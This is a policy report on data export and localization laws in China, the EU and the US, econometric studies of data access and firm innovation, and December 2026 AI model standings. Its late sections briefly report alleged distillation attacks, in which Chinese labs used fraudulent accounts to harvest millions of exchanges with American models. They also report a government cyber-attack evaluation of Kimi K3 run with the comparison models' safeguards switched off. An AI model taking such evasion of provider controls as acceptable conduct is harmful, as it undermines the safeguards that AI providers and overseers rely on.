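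Other changes in 2026 have increased supervision. Since August 20, organizations that handle important data have had to assess their security risks every year and report to their regulators, Xinhua reported. The revised Cybersecurity Law makes it easier to act against foreign companies, in serious cases by freezing their assets, according to Conventus Law. Greenberg Traurig (2026) lists new guidelines on exporting vehicle data.

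The negative lists are likely to get narrower. MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026) reports that a June plan to attract foreign investment promises lists more specific to each use, and national standards for identifying important data in manufacturing, cars, drugs and other industries. Shanghai promised in October to add sectors and keep its list up to date. Regulators are thus trying to screen less data and watch the screened data more closely.

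### Europe's conditions on personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, any transfer of personal data outside the European Economic Area needs a legal basis in the regulation's chapter on transfers, however few people the data covers. Remote access counts as a transfer, as it does in China. The easiest basis is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that a country protects data about as well as the EU does. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Brazil have one, but China does not. American companies can receive data if they have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025.

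Without an adequacy decision, the exporter usually signs standard contractual clauses with the recipient. It must also check whether the law of the recipient's country would prevent the recipient from following the clauses, for example by giving the police wide access to the data. If so, the exporter has to add safeguards that solve the problem, such as encryption with keys held in Europe, or stop the transfer. Narrow exceptions apply, such as when a person explicitly consents after being told of the risks. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

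Ireland's data protection authority applied these rules to transfers to China in May 2025, when it fined TikTok €530 million. Most of the fine, €485 million, was for letting staff in China access European users' data without showing that Chinese law protected it to an equivalent standard. TikTok appealed. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful content because it sent German users' data to China. European regulators also enforce the rules against transfers to other countries, and their largest fine of this kind, €1.2 billion in 2023, was for Meta's transfers to the United States.

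The EU places few limits on exporting non-personal data. A 2018 regulation forbids member states from requiring companies to store such data domestically, except for public security. The Data Act adds one restriction by requiring cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data stored in the EU if handing it over would break European law. A foreign court order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement, and otherwise only under strict conditions. The act does not stop a German turbine maker from selling its maintenance logs to a Chinese developer. China's rule is simpler and bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

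Health records have their own storage rules. Once the European Health Data Space opens to researchers, the bodies that grant access must store and process personal records in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision. Researchers will be able to take out only anonymous results. National law can go further. Since July 2024, German hospitals have been allowed to process patient data in the cloud only in the EU, in a few closely associated countries or in a country with an adequacy decision, and the cloud company must have an office in Germany.

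### American limits on sales to adversaries

The United States has no general duty to store data at home. Its main restriction is a Justice Department rule that took effect on April 8, 2025, under a 2024 executive order. The rule covers six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies at least half-owned from those countries and people who mainly live there. It applies to sensitive data on Americans above these amounts, counted over the previous 12 months:

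| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as names with device numbers | More than 100,000 people |

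The rule covers sensitive data on government staff and on locations near certain government sites in any quantity. It also covers anonymized, coded and encrypted data.

The rule bars American companies from selling or licensing bulk data to covered parties, and from giving them access to bulk genomic data in any other business deal. A company may hire a covered person, use a covered supplier or accept a covered investor only if it meets federal security requirements designed to keep the covered party from seeing usable data. A company that sells bulk data to a buyer in any other foreign country must make the buyer promise not to resell it to a country of concern. Violators can be fined about $378,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher, for each violation, and deliberate violations can bring 20 years in prison.

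A separate 2024 law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, applies no matter how many people's data is involved. It bars data brokers from giving sensitive data that can identify an American to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any company in which owners from those countries hold 20 percent or more. It covers only firms that pass on data they did not collect directly from the people it describes. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of more than $53,000 per violation.

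Enforcement of both has been light. The Justice Department gave companies until July 2025 to comply, provided they were already trying to, and had announced no penalty by early 2026. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to 13 brokers. A proposed class action filed the same month accused the computer maker Lenovo of exposing Americans' browsing data to China in breach of the Justice Department's rule, but private plaintiffs have to sue under a different law.

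The six main restrictions compare as follows:

| Restriction | What triggers it | Minimum amount | Procedure | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, personal information | Any foreign recipient | 100,000 people, or one if sensitive | Contract, certification or assessment | 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue |
| China, important data | Any foreign recipient | None | Assessment | 10 million yuan |
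| EU, data protection regulation | Recipient outside the European Economic Area | One person | Adequacy decision, standard clauses or narrow exception | €20 million or 4% of revenue |
| EU, Data Act | Foreign government request to a cloud provider | None | Refusal unless conditions hold | Set by each country |
| US, Justice Department rule | Deal with a covered country or person | 100 to 100,000 people | Ban, or security requirements | $378,000 or twice the deal; prison |
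| US, broker law | Broker transfer to four countries | One person | Ban | Over $53,000 per violation |

### Scans of 50,000 patients

Suppose a hospital has chest scans of 50,000 patients, and research teams in Shanghai, Frankfurt and Boston all need them to train a tumor detector. Whether the teams abroad can have the scans depends mostly on which country the hospital is in.

A Shanghai hospital sending scans of 50,000 patients to Germany or the United States needs a security assessment. The scans are sensitive personal information even after staff have replaced the names with codes, and 50,000 is five times the national threshold. Shanghai's own list has no chapter on health, and the lists it can borrow are written for companies. A Beijing AI company with the same scans would also need an assessment, because "50,000 or more" includes exactly 50,000 under Chinese law. With 49,999 patients,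 the company could use a standard contract, but the hospital would still need an assessment. A 2018 health ministry rule also requires the hospital to keep its own copy in China.

Irreversible anonymization would take the scans out of the personal information rules. They could still count as important data, but the drug chapters of the Beijing and Jiangsu lists set the threshold for medical images at 100,000 people. China Briefing reports the same figure for treatment records in Shanghai's new classification guidance. The Beijing list also sets a threshold of 10,000 people for bodily data on a particular group or region, and a cautious lawyer might apply it to the scans. China's separate approval system for human genetic material excludes medical images.

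A hospital in Frankfurt needs a legal ground for using health data and a separate basis for transferring it. A company in Boston may have joined the Data Privacy Framework, but most nonprofit hospitals cannot, because the Federal Trade Commission has no authority over them. A nonprofit hospital there would usually sign standard contractual clauses instead. These clauses would be much harder to defend for a transfer to Shanghai after the TikTok decision, because the team there has to see the images to work with them, which rules out encryption as a safeguard. Truly anonymous scans could go to either city, but the Frankfurt hospital would have to be confident that nobody could match a scan to a patient.

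A hospital in Boston can send the scans to Frankfurt without any transfer procedure once it has removed the identifiers listed in the federal medical privacy rules. If it sells the scans, it must add the clause against resale to China. Selling them to a company in Shanghai is illegal because 50,000 patients exceeds the 10,000-person limit, which covers anonymized data too. If the Shanghai team labels the scans under contract, the security requirements apply and would probably keep the team from seeing the images. The rule targets commercial deals, so it usually doesn't cover unpaid academic exchanges. It also exempts much federally funded research, as well as clinical trials that the drug regulator oversees.

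| Hospital's location | Sending coded scans | Sending irreversibly anonymized scans |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Security assessment for either city | Probably free to leave |
| Frankfurt | Possible to Boston, very difficult to Shanghai | Free to leave |
| Boston | Easy to Frankfurt; no sale to Shanghai | Same as for coded scans |

The teams could avoid most of this with federated learning, which would leave the scans in each hospital and send only updated models abroad. But trained models sometimes reveal details of individual records, so the hospitals would still have to test for leaks. The American and Chinese hospitals might also need a ruling on whether the updated models fall under their countries' export rules.

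### The denial argument

If companies now hold the scarce data, as the USCC staff argue, a government could try to use localization to gain an AI advantage by keeping that data from foreign developers. This works only if those developers need the data, have no substitute and can't get its value in another form. Keeping data at home also makes other countries' data harder to get.

The three hospitals show how the gains and losses depend on who has more data. Assume that each city has scans of 50,000 patients, and that the part of the model's error caused by too little data falls with the exponent that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted for text, 0.3658. (Nobody has shown that scans follow this rule, so the numbers are only an illustration.) If all three pool their scans, that part of the error falls to 0.67 of its level with one city's scans alone, because 3^−0.3658 is 0.67. If Shanghai withdraws,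 its level returns to 1, while Frankfurt and Boston, with 100,000 patients between them, rise to 0.78. The withdrawal therefore raises this part of the error by 16 percent for Frankfurt and Boston and by 49 percent for Shanghai.

The result reverses if Shanghai has scans of 200,000 patients. Withdrawing then raises its own error by 16 percent and the other two's error by 49 percent. A country therefore gains an advantage over its rivals by withholding data only if it has more of that kind of data than they can pool, and even then its own models get worse.

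China is unlikely to have such an advantage in chest scans, given the size of Europe's planned cancer image collection. It may have one in factory and robot data, as the USCC staff expect, but export law only lightly regulates this data. The headcount rules address privacy risk, so they don't apply to a welding robot's force readings. Such readings can leave the country unless officials have declared them important, and so far the detailed chapters on industrial data deal mainly with cars, aircraft and medical devices. In most factories, the owner's fear of competitors limits data exports more than the law does.

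Self-driving cars are the best test, because the law is strict and at least one foreign developer clearly wanted the data. Beijing's list classifies camera and radar data from 100,000 or more vehicles as important. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that China would not let Tesla send its driving video abroad and that the United States would not let Tesla train its software in China. Tesla instead used simulations and videos of Chinese streets from the public internet, and released an early version of its driver assistance in China the next month. These substitutes were good enough for a launch, though Musk admitted that China's bus lanes had been particularly difficult. The restrictions mainly affected Tesla's product in China, since the company had plenty of American data for American roads. A Chinese rival would face the same problem in the United States.

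A trained model can also take much of the data's value abroad when the data itself has to stay. Shanghai's list, for example, treats AI datasets made from sensitive Chinese weather records as important data but expressly excludes weather models and the data those models generate. A foreign forecaster could therefore use a Chinese model, or train its own model on the Chinese model's output, without receiving the records. Foreign users can likewise benefit from whatever freely downloadable Chinese language models learned from local text. To deny rivals this value, Beijing would have to restrict the models too, which would conflict with its policy of spreading them.

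Chinese developers have less access to foreign data. The American ban on sales and Europe's transfer rules would exist without Chinese localization, so China's own policy does not cause most of this loss. One Chinese rule does add to it. A foreign hospital can send scans to China for processing and take them back under an exemption from China's export rules, but the exemption ends once anyone adds Chinese patients' data. A joint dataset combines the two, so foreign partners have a reason to keep their data out. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2025), writing in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, criticize their country's rules for treating too many ordinary data flows as security risks.

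Beijing's reforms suggest that officials take this cost seriously, along with the cost to foreign investment and trade. Since 2024 they have raised the thresholds, let cities exempt whole categories of data and approved most applications to export important data. They would be unlikely to do this if their main aim were to deprive foreign AI developers of data. They still control exports of data that could reveal military sites, infrastructure or valuable technology, and the same controls can cover test data that laboratories want to share for AI safety. The planned national standards could tighten the rules, because a broad definition of important data in manufacturing would bring robot and machine records under export review for the first time. It would also bind foreign carmakers and electronics companies with factories in China, which could respond by collecting less data there.

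## Econometric studies: effects of government data, privacy law and localization on firms

Economists have measured some of the ways firms respond to data laws and policies by comparing firms that gained or lost access to data with similar firms that did not. Their strongest result comes from China and is about data that police gave directly to AI companies rather than through a data exchange.

### Police video and facial-recognition software

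*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. These companies need many images of the same faces from different angles, which police street cameras record. When a police department hires a company to analyze its video, the company gets access to the data and can use it, or an algorithm trained on it, in other products, such as software that tracks shoppers in a store. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system able to store and analyze at least 30 million facial images.

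The three economists compared companies that all had police contracts, but in places with different numbers of cameras. Comparing companies with and without contracts would mislead, because a contract also brings money, reputation and political connections. They matched 7,837 facial-recognition companies with government procurement records from 2013 to 2019. They called a contract "data-rich" if, when the police signed it, the prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median. They counted the software products that each company registered with the government before and after its first police contract.

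Companies in both groups released more software afterwards, and the difference between their gains is the estimated effect of the extra data:

| New products within three years of the first police contract | Contract with little data | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government software | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The extra 1.9 commercial products were a 20 percent increase over what these companies had made before the contract, and the extra 2.9 government products were a 52 percent increase. About three-quarters of the commercial gain came with any police contract, and one-quarter came from the richer data. The estimate of 1.9 has a margin of error of about 1.1 either way. Eighteen months after the contract, the difference was still only 0.5 products, too small to distinguish from chance.

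The companies that won data-rich contracts were somewhat stronger to begin with, which could explain the result. They were about two and a half years older on average, had more capital ($35 million against $20 million) and had already made more software. But the output of the two groups had not diverged in the two years before the contract. The result also held after the economists controlled for each company's age, capital, funding and earlier output, and for the contract's value and the prefecture's wealth. It held without Beijing and Shanghai, and among companies working outside their home province, where they have fewer political ties. The same was true of subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract, so the new one did little for their reputation.

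Beraja and colleagues could not see how much video each company received, so they used the number of cameras as a stand-in. They counted products but did not measure how accurately the software recognized faces. The program that sorted products into commercial and government software was right about 72 percent of the time, although random sorting errors would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

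The larger problem is that the result may not apply elsewhere. Street video of identifiable people had no close private substitute, whereas most text does. The companies were also training specialized recognition models before 2020. A developer of a general-purpose language model already has trillions of tokens, so more data should help it much less. Beraja and colleagues suggest that health records and satellite data might work like police video, because governments hold most of this data.

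For China's data policy, the study is good evidence that a state can help AI companies by letting them work with its records. It is weak evidence that data exchanges help them, because the police did not sell the video. Licensed operators of public data may not have the same effect either, since they mostly sell answers drawn from the records without sharing the records themselves. Beraja and colleagues also warn that giving data to chosen firms could discourage new firms from entering the industry.

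### Exports of surveillance AI

Two follow-up studies examined whether this industry became a world leader. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined police contracts signed in places that had just had above-median political unrest. Two years after winning its first such contract, a company had released about 10 more products, an increase of 48.6 percent, and was three times as likely to start exporting. The 48.6 percent is measured against the company's own past, so it includes the effects of money and reputation as well as data. Companies without contracts did not release less software as a result, which suggests that the contracts added to the industry's total output.

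Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 announced cross-border sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215. China's lead is clearer when compared with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. For exporters other than China, a sale of surveillance AI to a given country was about 36 percentage points less likely than a sale of another advanced technology, while for China it was about 12 points more likely. The 47-point gap measures China's particular strength in surveillance AI, and no other country came within 10 points of it.

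This is the closest the economic literature comes to showing a national AI lead that state data helped build. But the export study does not isolate the effect of the data. Beraja and colleagues also credit subsidies, programs to recruit AI talent, and the government's own demand for surveillance. China's sales, unlike America's, leaned toward autocracies and weak democracies. A company can lead in such a market because it has experience serving a police state, even if a rival's algorithm is just as accurate. The study counts deals through 2021, so it cannot show whether foreign companies could have matched the technology within a year or two.

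### How much the GDPR raised the cost of data

If more data helps firms, rules that make data harder to use should hurt them. The best-documented case is the EU's GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a large cloud company's records of how many gigabytes each of its customers stored and how many hours of computing each used every month. The records cover tens of thousands of customers from 2015 to 2021. The study compares EU firms with American firms in the same industry, leaving out multinationals because they operate under several sets of rules.

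Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data than the American firms and used 15 percent less computing, so their data stored per unit of computing had fallen by about 12 percent. Data and computing were hard to substitute for each other. If data becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to computing, a firm cuts its ratio of data to computing by only 3 to 4 percent.

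Demirer and colleagues then asked how large a rise in the price of data would have made firms behave this way. Their answer was 22 percent on average, which covers the costs of security, record-keeping and possible fines. The effect on a firm's total costs was far smaller:

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
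| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Total costs rose little because data makes up only 23 percent of firms' combined spending on data and computing, and both are a small part of most firms' budgets. The extra cost still came to €18.1 billion a year across the EU industries in the study. The cost of data rose more for small firms than for large ones.

These figures cover only day-to-day costs, not any inventions that firms gave up or the value of better privacy. Cloud records also show how much data a firm stores, but not what kind. A retailer that deleted ten-year-old customer addresses would count as having less data, although no AI developer would have wanted them. The study therefore shows that privacy law made European firms use less data, but it does not show that the law made European AI worse.

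Other research on the GDPR has mostly found effects in the same direction. Demirer and colleagues cite studies that found less investment in technology start-ups, fewer website visits and more concentration among advertising companies. They also cite a study that found no short-term effect on the connections between internet networks, and another that found advertisers targeted their customers better after the law took effect.

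### Did the GDPR remove a third of Android apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new apps. In its model of the app market, users' gains from apps also fell by about a third in the long run.

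Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no comparison group. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that did not meet newer technical standards, the first removal on this scale in its store's ten years. The number of apps in the store fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar collapse, losing about 8 percent of its apps before the law took effect and about 10 percent over the following quarters. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16 percent between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018.

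The Oxford critique is convincing on the number of apps that disappeared but weaker on new apps. A stricter review at Google might explain part of the fall in new apps, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Apple's store is also an imperfect comparison, since developers there pay $99 a year and have a reason to withdraw apps that earn nothing. The safest reading is that the GDPR made some apps unprofitable and that the one-third figure is too high. The law also had its intended effect. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the app study, European apps became less intrusive.

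If the app study is right, it would matter more for AI than the cloud study, because it concerns products that were never released rather than the cost of existing ones. Its findings are also harder to check for the same reason.

### What localization costs the country that imposes it

The GDPR limits the use of data at home as well as its export, so these studies can't isolate the cost of keeping data in a country. Economists trying to estimate that cost have had to rely on models and indexes. The best-known early figures come from the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank in Brussels that favors free trade. In 2014 its economists estimated how much localization and related rules would raise costs in each industry, and put the results into a model of world trade. In the model, the rules that governments had passed or proposed by then would reduce GDP by 1.1 percent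 in China, 0.4 percent in the EU and 1.7 percent in Vietnam.

In 2021, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that receives money from technology companies, used OECD ratings of regulation to score countries on how far they restricted data. Over five years, a one-point rise in the score was associated with a 7 percent fall in trade, 2.9 percent lower productivity and 1.5 percent higher prices in industries that rely on data.

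Neither estimate deserves much weight. The 2014 model depends on an assumption about how strongly regulation affects productivity, and it predates China's main data laws. The 2021 score combines many kinds of rules, and governments that restrict data often restrict trade in other ways. As a rough check, the cloud study's €18.1 billion is about 0.1 percent of EU GDP, a quarter of the 2014 estimate for the EU, although the GDPR regulates far more than exports. The cloud study leaves out lost trade, so the two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the true costs of localization are modest for most firms.

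All these studies estimate losses to the country that makes the rules. None estimates the loss to foreign developers who can't get the data, which is also needed to support the argument that localization gives a country an AI lead.

### Studies of China's exchanges and pilot zones

Chinese economists have tried to measure the effects of data exchanges directly. Most treat the opening of an exchange as a natural experiment, comparing firms or cities that got one with those that did not, before and after the opening.

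Yang Yaping, Yang Xin and Chen Kai (2025), in *数据要素市场化对企业数字化创新的影响*, applied this method to companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock markets between 2009 and 2020. They classified 2.26 million patents by technology and counted each company's digital patents. After an exchange opened in its province, a company filed about 5.5 percent more digital patents than it otherwise would have, with a margin of error from about 1 to 10 percent. Before the openings, digital patenting had followed similar trends in companies whose provinces got an exchange and those whose provinces did not. The study found no effect when it repeated the analysis with false opening dates three years earlier.

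The gain appeared only among companies in eastern China, non-state-owned companies, and small and medium-sized companies. Yang and colleagues argue that large companies already have their own data and researchers, so they need an exchange less. This is plausible, but most developers of large AI models are big companies or are backed by them.

The main difficulty is that the exchanges sold very little data in those years. Yang and colleagues studied exchanges that opened between 2015 and 2018, using data that ends in 2020, when even the Guiyang exchange was selling almost nothing. Sales that small can't have raised patenting across whole provinces. A more likely cause is something else that came with an exchange, such as subsidies, new data centers or officials eager to promote digital business. Yang and colleagues tested other channels, including companies' digital assets, access to digital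 finance and citations between companies' patents, but did not measure whether any company bought data.

The study's statistics may also make the result look more certain than it is. The study counts every city in a province as having an exchange once one opens anywhere in it, yet calculates the margin of error as if each city were a separate test. A newer method, designed for policies that start at different times in different places, produced an estimated effect about twice as large but so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

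Other researchers have used the same openings to explain very different things:

- Du Chuanzhong, Cao Xiaoxi and Liu Shutong (2025) studied 284 cities from 2007 to 2021 and found that exchanges lowered carbon emissions per unit of output.
- Chen Jianxing and Ji Qiang (2025) found that exchanges raised "new quality productive forces", an official term for advanced, technology-led production. Ji works at the Shanghai Data Exchange's research institute.
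- Zheng Guoqiang, Zhang Xinyuan and Zhao Xinyu (2024) found that exchanges led companies to file more green patents but did not improve their quality. They call this "strategic" innovation, the kind that companies do to please officials and investors.

An exchange might cause all of these effects, but so might the general growth of the cities that opened one. If prosperous cities were already cleaning up, digitizing and patenting faster, each study's estimate of the exchange's effect would include part of that growth. The finding on patent quality is a particular reason for caution about the result from Yang and colleagues, who counted patents without measuring their quality.

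Zheng Zhiqiang, He Jiali and Chen Yao (2025), in *公共数据开放与企业数字技术创新*, found that companies invented more digital technology after their city opened a free public data site, and that better data was associated with more invention. Zheng Guoqiang (2026) reports that a data exchange and an open data site together did more to draw companies into digital innovation networks than either did alone. Free data that companies can use is a more believable cause of innovation than an exchange without sales, but cities with good data sites probably also have better governments and infrastructure, which could also explain the results.

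### How officials chose the test cities

A related group of studies examines the effects of China's national big data comprehensive pilot zones, which the central government set up from 2016 to gather data and data businesses in particular regions. The first zone was in Guizhou, the province that includes Guiyang, and others soon followed in Shanghai, the area around Beijing, and the Pearl River Delta. Researchers have credited the zones with effects on a range of outcomes, including new technology and jobs. *Effect evaluation of national big data comprehensive experimental zone* (Hong, 2026) extends this research to financial technology.

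Apart from Guizhou and a few others, these are among the richest and most technologically advanced parts of China. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang 2025) found the same pattern in policy experiments since 1980. An earlier version of the paper reported that more than 80 percent of experiments took place in areas more developed than average. Local politicians also put extra effort into making the experiments succeed, and did not repeat that effort when the policy went national. The central government did not fully account for either problem when it drew conclusions from the experiments.

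Suppose that digital patents per company rise from 10 to 16 in a pilot zone and from 10 to 14 elsewhere. The usual method estimates the policy's effect as 2 patents per company. If the zone would have reached 15 without the policy because it had better universities, the real effect was 1. If a governor also gave the zone's companies extra grants to impress Beijing, and those grants account for the remaining patent, the data policy had no effect on patents.

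Researchers try to account for differences between regions by checking that the zones were not already growing faster, matching each zone with similar places, or using newer statistical methods. *政策驱动、数据要素集聚与企业关键数字技术创新* (2026), a study of listed companies from 2009 to 2022, adds machine learning to adjust for many regional differences at once. These methods can adjust for differences that appear in the data, but not for grants or political attention that began at the same time as the zone, which is the problem Wang and Yang describe. Yang Yaping and colleagues argue that exchanges are a cleaner test than the zones because local governments opened them without a national pilot program. That removes the central government's choice of places, but an ambitious city can still open an exchange and support its technology companies at the same time.

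The police-video study is more convincing because all the companies in its main comparison had won the same kind of contract, so most of the benefits of winning one cancel out. A similar study of data exchanges would compare companies that had all joined an exchange but bought different amounts of data. Exchanges do not publish their members' purchases, which is probably why nobody seems to have done such a study.

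### What nobody has measured

The Chinese research measures patents, emissions and productivity, the police-video research measures software products, and the European research measures storage, costs and apps. None of these studies measures whether a general-purpose AI model became more capable because its developer bought data on an exchange, and no such study appears to exist.

Better econometrics alone would not fill this gap. Comparisons between firms need hundreds of firms, and China has far fewer developers of large general-purpose models. These developers also change their methods, computing power and data at the same time, so an outsider could not tell which change improved a model.

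A training experiment could test whether purchased data improves a model more than other data does. A developer would train the same model twice, once with the data it had bought and once with an equal amount from elsewhere, and compare the results on tests the model had not trained on. The cost would be manageable at a small scale, and the answer would be clearest for factory or medical data, where the gains from more data are least known. The National Data Administration's trials on a benchmark model come closest to this design, but officials announced them without results.

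## Observed model performance: where state data could still matter

No one has published an experiment that trains a model on exchange data, so the remaining evidence is the performance of finished models. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models are American. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and a few months behind. The EU, which has written the most rules for data sharing, leads in neither group.

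### National standings in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in days. It counts the days since a public proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

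The gap grows by a day every day until the next release, so models are easier to compare on the day their developers published them:

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

Each of the three Chinese models was closer to the leader than the one before, but the American Llama had been almost as close in 2024. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, or seven on average. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months. Raschka's figures are smaller partly because a model is closest to the leader on the day it comes out.

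An overall index can also hide a wide gap in one skill. British and American government testers simulated an attack on a company network for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards and ran only a few tests on Kimi K3, so the results are preliminary.

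### Why the standings cannot isolate data

The comparison is weak evidence on whether state data markets help or hurt a country's AI performance. The country without such a market leads, but there are only three economies to compare, and they differ in almost everything that affects AI.

Stanford's AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In May 2023 it had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. Defenders of China's policy could cite this trend, since trade on China's data exchanges grew quickly over the same period, but Chinese developers' experience and their use of American models' outputs also grew quickly.

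Chips are the most obvious other influence. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that engineers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July repeatedly put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese companies therefore still train their best models mainly on Nvidia chips, which they reach through partners abroad. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in making US chip controls look harmful, but if its estimate is right, chips affect its pace far more than any plausible change in its data supply.

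Funding differs just as much. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, according to the same Stanford index. Those figures exclude state money, and Graylin says DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. China's advantage may instead be competition among its companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones, although Graylin saw far fewer models on show in Shanghai than a year earlier. Talent also matters, and the Stanford index records a steep fall in the number of AI specialists moving to the United States.

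The standings are not enough to determine whether data policy helps Moonshot, because different combinations of causes could produce the same gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. If the chip shortage lowers Kimi's score by 40 points and distillation raises it by 9, data policy contributes nothing. If distillation raises it by only 4, data policy could be contributing 5.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed about its data

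Developers' own accounts of their training data are more direct evidence. DeepSeek says it pretrained DeepSeek-V3, the base of the R1 model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, on 14.8 trillion tokens drawn only from web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* collects and grades the company's disclosures. DeepSeek also licenses data from third parties under signed agreements, but it doesn't name them, so it earned no points for disclosing its licensed sources. The South China Morning Post reported that a later company document listed the same two sources, public web pages and authorized third-party data.

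For later training, DeepSeek uses questions and answers prepared by its own researchers. A small portion may be based on what users type, though users can opt out.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report for the company's next generation of models, has a section on how the company built a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. The corpus contains mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. Engineers filtered out mass-produced, machine-written pages. They then trained specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, and trained a single model to imitate them. The section on the corpus mentions neither a data exchange nor a government dataset.

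Despite that omission, DeepSeek could still have bought data on an exchange, since a licensed supplier could have sold through one. But the listed material looks nothing like the credit checks and traffic queries that exchanges mostly sell. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba may source data differently.

According to the same report, DeepSeek trained two V4 models on almost the same amount of text, 32 trillion tokens for the smaller one and 33 trillion for the larger, which has more than five times as many parameters. Before post-training, the smaller model scored 30.1 percent on a test of short factual questions and the larger one 55.2 percent. The previous generation scored 28.3 percent. Training a smaller model on a bigger corpus thus gained little on this test, and most of the improvement came with size, which requires more chips.

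### Learning from American models

American companies accuse Chinese ones of taking a shortcut by distilling their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

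These accusations come from competitors, but there is other evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chinese developers have since turned to Google's Gemini because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

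DeepSeek denies part of this. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the company's researchers told the referees of their R1 paper that the model did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. They acknowledged that the web pages in the model's corpus included text from other AI models.

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or only 0.05 percent of the V4 corpus. But post-training needs much less data than pretraining, and DeepSeek began R1's reasoning training with only thousands of examples. A few billion well-chosen tokens from a stronger model could therefore be more useful than trillions of ordinary ones. No Chinese data exchange can sell anything comparable unless a Chinese model takes the lead.

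The performance of general-purpose models therefore offers little support for the claim that state-organized data markets provide an advantage. The case is stronger in fields where the data comes from machines, patients or cameras.

### Humanoid robots and state-funded training centers

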